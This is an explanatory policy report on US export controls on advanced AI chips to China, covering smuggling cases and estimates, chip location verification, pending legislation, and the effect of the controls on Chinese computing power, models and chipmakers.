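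Servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap in the trade data would represent about 100,000 chips, more than a fifth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's main estimate. But not every server contains AI chips, and two countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, such as a stop in a third port. Epoch AI claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling on this scale.

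C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

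The two sets of records cover only about 500 chips, assuming the universities' average price of about $30,000. C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it, and its procurement search covered six months, so it almost certainly missed most of the trade. Its report is much better evidence of who buys the chips and how they travel than of how many are traded.

### Hardware traces in Chinese models

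In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for evidence in the models themselves. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Training changes most of these numbers, but a few keep their initial values, and DePue argued that those values show which chip generated them.

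A developer begins by filling a new model with random-looking numbers, which software generates from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this work among parallel workers, and their number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simple example in which one worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but into positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on each.

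Some of a model's initial random weights remain unchanged after training because they belong to symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for those that best matched these weights, then tested the best matches on weights he had kept out of the search. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched its Hopper chips.

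The strongest result is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DePue ran ordinary software on a Blackwell B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of the model's weights. An H100 could not reproduce them, but it did reproduce the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

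AMD's MI300X can produce the same arrangement if someone switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled out the MI300X for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently, and the surviving values matched Nvidia's. He could not rule it out for the other five models but considers it very unlikely. Using the MI300X would hardly clear the developers, since exporting it to China also requires a license.

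The evidence that these developers had access to Blackwell chips is strong, but it does not show that they smuggled any. A company could have generated a model's initial weights on Blackwell chips and trained it on other hardware. It could also have rented Blackwell chips abroad, since a model's weights do not show where the chips were located. The study acknowledges both limits, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. It estimates that the models required about 12,000 Blackwell chips (plausible range 7,000 to 22,000), assuming the same type of chip was also used for training. ByteDance's reported plan for Malaysia involved three times the 12,000 estimate.

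DePue's results have also had little outside checking. He says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he has not named the researchers. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The general idea has some independent support. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to identify a model from traces of its random starting values, though these come from the seed rather than the chip.

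The method may not work for long. The Decoder reported that an American official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove technical signs of them before its next release. DePue found no usable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer that knows about the method can easily generate its starting numbers another way.

### The Supermicro prosecution

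In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the American server maker Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Supermicro (2026) noted that it was not a defendant and said it had placed Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

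According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and brokers had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent many to China. Prosecutors give a specific amount only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer had no room to store or use so many servers, and that most of what it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

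The buyer still had to account for the missing servers. Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking servers and moved serial number stickers onto them before a Commerce Department inspection, according to The Vanguard's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025. A year earlier, The Information had described smugglers using copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors, so the weakness of relying on stickers was already known.

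Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. His plea does not prove that the others are guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November 2. Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

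### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the largest known buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that it emerged in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created an offshore unit. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia had located equipment at Megaspeed's sites that accounted for only about 86,000 of them.

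The figure of 50,000 missing chips in Epoch AI's list comes from this difference. The difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, since some of the chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

Investigators also have to establish who owns the company, because if its ultimate parent were Chinese, the headquarters test would cover even its chips in Malaysia. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure and concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

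dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* summarizes a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation that the Commerce and Justice Departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments did not announce any charges in their statement.

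Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, apparently kept receiving large shipments of chips for another eight months after that, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If so, one part of the government allowed sales to a company that another part was investigating for smuggling. Otherwise, Nvidia's ban failed to cover its customer's subsidiary.

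Officials confirmed the investigation only after news outlets reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials disagree about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and China denies the allegation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The reported affair matters for enforcement because BIS relies on sellers to check their own customers, and a personal relationship could compromise those checks. No public finding shows that it influenced a sale.

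The reports also exposed a dispute within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In late November, Commerce moved to blacklist Megaspeed and Speedmatrix (Business Today's *US moves to blacklist Singapore AI firm at centre of Nvidia scandal*). BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a conviction or even an indictment, yet it waited about 17 months after the inspection. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since agents interviewed its chief executive.

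### What BIS can do

BIS is small for the amount of trade it oversees. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and roughly 600 employees, who handled all controlled products, including chips. The servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme cost about 13 times that budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

BIS has little capacity for inspections abroad. It made between about 1,000 and 1,500 overseas checks a year in the early 2020s, and in 2023 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Export control officers have no police powers in foreign countries and need the host government's cooperation, which is why Singaporean officials joined the visit to Megaspeed. China limits inspections on its territory, so BIS mostly has to catch diverted chips before they arrive there.

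A willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, often without proving intent, and can bar a company from American exports. But a fine does little to deter a shell company like Hsu's, which had almost no assets. Suppliers have much more to lose, so penalties probably do more good by making server makers examine suspicious orders than by punishing buyers afterwards.

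The two departments said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations. They also claimed that export control penalties had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. If that claim refers to total fines, it is hard to reconcile with the record, because BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023, and eighteen times that one penalty would be $5.4 billion.

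In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Paying informants suits smuggling cases well because the alleged schemes involved many warehouse workers, brokers and sales staff. It would also give BIS more leads to investigate, and the bill's fund depends on collecting fines.

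### How a chip could show where it is

Dummy servers can carry real serial numbers, but they cannot do what a working chip does. Location verification uses this difference. In the best-known version, a chip answers a timed signal:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
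4. The server calculates the farthest the chip could be.

The calculation is:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fiber, where light is slower.

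A smuggler can't make a chip's answer arrive sooner, so a fast answer shows that the chip is close to the server. The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and using a computer in Malaysia to forward the signal to a chip in China would add to the delay. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because slow networks, overloaded equipment or the smuggler could also have caused the delay. If a chip repeatedly answers too slowly or stops answering, BIS has a reason to inspect but not proof of a crime. To defeat the test, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, which is difficult if the manufacturer has protected it well.

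Regular signals would have made the alleged Supermicro deception much harder, and would have shown quickly whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in the region. They are less useful for locating chips near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. Some customers keep their chips off the internet for security reasons, and those chips would need another kind of check.

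Location verification cannot identify who is using a chip either. A chip in Johor that a Beijing company rents would pass every test. The method therefore addresses smuggling but does not help enforce the November 2026 remote access rule.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued publicly against building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips. He wrote that any hidden means of control would be a weakness that hackers could find, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device meant to give the American government access to encrypted calls. Nvidia also worries about losing customers. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had cited American proposals to track chips when they raised security concerns about the H20.

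Supporters reply that measuring a delay does not require being able to switch a chip off or read what it is computing. This answers most of Reber's argument, which was mainly about remote control, but foreign customers have to trust that the new software does only what Nvidia claims. Publishing the code and letting outsiders test it would help, though some customers would still object to reporting to an American company at all.

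In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

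Nvidia's own software supports Foster's position. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built software that customers could install to check where their chips were, partly by measuring how long signals took to reach Nvidia's servers. This suggests that the basic method is feasible, but it does not show that the method works against smugglers, who would not install optional software.

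### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges became public. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Manufacturers would also have to report to the Commerce Department any credible information about diversion.

Reports differ on whether the bill makes location tracking compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from supporters, says the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says the bill does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

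The committee's text supports the second account. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose which to require. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections. The alleged staging of dummy servers in the Supermicro case makes this a serious objection. If Commerce chose announced audits, the act would mostly repeat a method that smugglers have reportedly already learned to defeat.

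The flexibility has advantages, because a law that specified one technology could become outdated and audits are the only option for chips that never connect to the internet. But the flexibility also leaves the most important decision to the department that lawmakers have criticized for its handling of Megaspeed. The act is the chip-tracking bill in the pending defense package, and Eastland reported that negotiators made few changes to it.

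## Effect on the computing power and models of Chinese AI developers

US controls have limited the number of advanced chips that Chinese developers can use and raised the cost of working without them. But the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. Some analysts conclude that the controls failed. Others expect the controls to do most of their damage in other ways, such as by limiting how many experiments a developer can run or how many users it can serve.

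### How much computing power Chinese developers have

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public count, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026.

| Source | Main chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the October 2022 controls | A100 | 63,000 | 395,000–570,000 for all legal purchases |
| Bought legally after that | A800, H800, H20 | 400,000 | (included above) |
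| Smuggled | H100, H200, B200 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | Various | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | Huawei Ascend and others | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chips from before the controls make up about 2 percent of the total computing power. Smuggling and renting abroad together supplied more than half. Licensed H200s arrived after this count and, judging by Nvidia's revenue, probably added fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

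The count compares chips by arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s, even though an H20 can serve a single user faster than an H100. It may overvalue Chinese-made chips, because outsiders have rarely tested whether these chips reach their advertised speed.

A second author at ChinaTalk started instead from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not share their numbers until they had finished. The second author described much of his method as guesswork and said both estimates could be wrong by the same amount.

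A reader's comment on the first article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals the output of about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

The total grew quickly in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Before BIS issued the remote access rule, IFP expected 8.8 million in 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. If the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, the total would still grow to about 6 million.

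### The American lead in computing power

Estimates of the American lead range between about 7 to 1 and 16 to 1, depending on what analysts count. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It found that 72 percent of the computing power was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China.

The gap is wider when computing power is counted by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips and includes only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers, so it understates what Chinese developers can use. IFP's estimate of a 16-fold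 American lead covers computing power for training.

The gap between the largest Chinese and US sites is even wider. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This gap matters most for large training runs.

A developer that stops adding chips also falls behind quickly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and at that pace the world's total eventually doubles about as fast. If a country with 10 percent of the total bought no more chips, its share would fall to 5 percent after nine months and 2.5 percent after 18.

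### What the alternatives cost

A Chinese developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips can use more Chinese ones, but this takes more money, electricity and time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which works out to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Its computers use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A server with Nvidia's B200 chips needs at most about 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power.

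Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's most in training. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the training work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 910C or 950DT chips. Cunningham applies this estimate to Kimi K3, a leading model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and finds that its final training run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a possible range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

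Chinese chips are at much less of a disadvantage for running a finished model than for training one. Cunningham estimates that three to five Ascend chips can replace one GB300 when running a model, and that the newest Ascend chips use about as much energy per token as a GB300 does. Developers can therefore save their Nvidia chips for training, as Cunningham believes DeepSeek and Moonshot do for their most important runs.

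Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Engineers who use it therefore spend time on problems that users of Nvidia's CUDA platform rarely have. Chip counts don't measure this lost time, which should decrease as more developers use the Chinese software.

### What Chinese executives say about shortages

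In November 2023, a month after BIS banned the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations," according to Business Recorder's *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic*. He expected the controls to first hurt its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies.

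In 2025 Tencent said a chip shortage was holding back its cloud growth because it was keeping its chips for its own use. Lau said that year that the company still had enough chips for training, according to RCR Wireless' *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips* (2025).

The remote access rule reversed the pattern. On November 18, 2026, Lau said the rule would probably slow development of Tencent's next model. But James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, expected little effect on cloud revenue, because customers mostly run finished models and Tencent could now run these on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). Tencent was not short of money, having spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on capital investment in the September quarter, more than in all of 2025.

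Lau also said the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data center plans abroad. Executives have reasons to reassure investors, so Lau's admission that training will slow is more convincing than Mitchell's confidence about revenue, though an executive could blame the rule for a delay that had another cause.

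Smaller developers have fewer chips to fall back on. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. By TPP, 4,000 B200s equal about 9,000 H100s, a little over half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. In November, Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*).

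### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models by how much earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In late 2026, Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average.

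The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller and shrinking gap in July 2026, but it looked only at cyber tasks and at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

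A third widely quoted figure makes the gap look almost negligible. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

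The 2.7 percent figure is the difference in ratings divided by the rating, and it means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, people's preferences would be the same but the gap would be 1.6 percent. People also can't easily judge which of two answers to a hard technical question is correct, so these ratings may miss much of the difference between frontier models.

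When models improve quickly, a model six months behind can be much weaker than the latest one. In November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

### The argument that the controls failed

Kumar and Sahu (2026) argue in *From Chips to LLMs* that the gap between American and Chinese chips has widened while the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed, which suggests that better hardware isn't producing better American models. They credit Chinese developers with using their chips more efficiently.

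The best-known technique is the mixture of experts, which divides a model's parameters into many groups and uses only a few groups for each token. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token. Cunningham estimates that Meituan trained it with about 10²⁵ operations, and that using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as many. Kimi K3 probably took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, if Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan. Both totals are below the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

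Many American developers use the same technique, so it doesn't cancel their advantage in chips.

Chinese developers can also reach users they lack the chips to serve, because most publish their models and companies in other countries can run them on their own Nvidia chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* calls this an "end-run round hardware bans." Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, adds that wide use helps developers improve the models, and counts more than 100,000 models that outsiders have built from Alibaba's Qwen. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the controls may have encouraged this strategy by making local, efficient models more valuable. If so, the controls helped create a competitor to American models in other countries.

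If efficiency made up for scarce chips, the gap between US and Chinese models should keep shrinking. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated the gap at three to six months and expected it to narrow. The British cyber results fit that prediction, but Epoch AI's broader index does not. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations consistently placed Chinese models behind over the past year, even as commentators kept describing China as catching up. China has made strong models despite the controls, but the evidence does not show that chips have stopped mattering.

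### What one good model does not show

Supporters of the controls expect them to hurt China's AI industry as a whole more than any single model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines. A developer with few chips can put most of them into one important training run, but this leaves fewer for everything else.

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training smaller versions and improving the model after the final run. A developer with fewer chips has to try fewer ideas, accept a smaller model or wait longer. Benchmark scores do not show these effects.

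Shortages of computing power for serving users are easier to see. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot admitted that the model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that year to avoid similar problems. In 2026 Moonshot nearly reached the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. These cases fit the prediction, although popular American services have also had to limit use. Tencent can serve its cloud customers with domestic chips, which is evidence against a general shortage of this kind.

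Supporters also argue that the controls take effect with a delay, because companies can keep using the chips they already have. Shortages would follow later, as they did at Tencent between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, so V3 was a poor test of the ban on those chips.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that the shortage will get worse as demand grows faster than Huawei's output. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Lau's warning in 2026 was more serious than his comments a year earlier, but its immediate cause was a new rule rather than growing demand.

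AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will remain three to six months behind the United States through 2028 because it lacks computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap is slightly larger, at six to seven months.

### How copying narrows the gap

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another company's strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other company's experiments without paying for them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of the companies' terms of use. China's government and several of the developers reject the accusation.

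ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word "drafting" for how Chinese developers benefit from following American work, as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. For example, they can read about methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply once it exists, or steal secrets. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

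If this is right, the chip shortage has a larger effect than the visible gap suggests, and the gap should widen when American companies make their models harder to copy. Anthropic strengthened its defenses against copying in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months. The remote access rule arrived at almost the same time as Anthropic's new defenses, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused any change.

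Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could give democracies a commanding lead in AI by 2028. It competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from both changes. Even without defenses against distillation, chip supply would limit its use, because a developer still needs chips to run the resulting model for its users.

### Estimating what would have happened without controls

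The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made without them. Nobody can observe that hypothetical progress, and US progress is a poor substitute for it because the two countries differ in more than their access to chips.

The most obvious difference between American and Chinese developers is money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers lack capital as well as computing power. They would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But the controls may be part of the reason they have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much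 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and a company that has to turn away subscribers because it lacks servers loses income.

Beijing blocked most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so lifting the American controls today would not necessarily bring many more chips into China. But without the controls, Beijing might have had less reason to push companies toward domestic chips.

Past sales give a rough idea of how much computing power China lost. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected countries had consistently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has been about 10 percent, so the controls might have cut that share by about half. This estimate could be too high, since American spending would have grown faster than Chinese spending anyway. The license applications for more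 than 3.4 million chips, though perhaps inflated, also suggest large unmet demand.

IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that a 16-fold lead in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead. The actual gap was about 6.5 months, so IFP concluded that distillation closes about half of the American lead, according to Heffernan's summary.

That conclusion depends on the rate used to convert a lead in computing power into months. A 16-fold lead equals 13 months only if American developers' effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better methods, grows about 13-fold a year. If it grew fivefold a year, the same lead would equal about 21 months. IFP also estimates the effect of distillation by subtraction, so the estimate includes anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as more efficient models or undercounted chips.

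The same figures allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. A sixteenfold lead in computing power is four doublings and accounts for 13 months, so each doubling adds about 3.3 months. If the controls halved Chinese computing power, they added about 3.3 months to the lead before copying and about 1.6 months to the visible gap. If they cut it to a quarter, they added twice as much. An effect of this size would be difficult to detect in Epoch AI's index, where the gap has varied by ten months.

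ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates only the effect of the November 2026 rule. It models the growth of Chinese computing power with and without the rule, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and calculates how much later China reaches the same level with the rule in place. For every 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. The rule would have to stop roughly half of that rented computing power to produce the six months in the title.

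Enforcement is the largest uncertainty in that model. The operator of the two largest data center sites in Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which might claim the exemption for recommender systems. The model measures a delay in computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the delay in the quality of AI models to be shorter because of copying. Chinese developers are now releasing AI models they trained before the rule took effect, so it will take time to check either delay.

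## Effect on China's own chip industry

Critics argue that the controls strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia orders from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly since 2022 and will probably supply most of the AI chips sold in China in 2026. But Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

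### What an AI chip needs besides a design

Factories make the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic, by printing circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. SMIC has only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nanometers, so it prints the finest patterns in several exposures. This takes longer, costs more and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

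Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. One defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Huawei reduced the size of its logic dies from roughly 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to roughly 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. Both chips join two logic dies. Epoch AI considers yield, the share of dies that work, the likely reason for the change. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones.

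High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Stacking and connecting the dies is difficult, and a fault at this stage can waste several good dies. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

### Which controls block each part

According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the October 2022 rules were meant to cut China off from high-end chips, the tools to make them, and the components Chinese companies would need to build such tools themselves. American companies don't make every essential tool, so Washington persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

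| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | License for tools bound for advanced Chinese chip factories, since October 2022 | No EUV exports to China; license for advanced DUV machines since September 2023, extended to some older models in 2024 | License for advanced lithography machines since July 2023 |
| Yield | License for many etching, deposition and inspection tools, and for Americans who help run advanced factories | License for some deposition tools since 2023 and more inspection tools since April 2025 | License for 23 types of equipment, including cleaning, etching and deposition tools |
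| HBM | License for the memory itself and for more of the tools to make it, since December 2024 | Only through the equipment rules | Only through the equipment rules |

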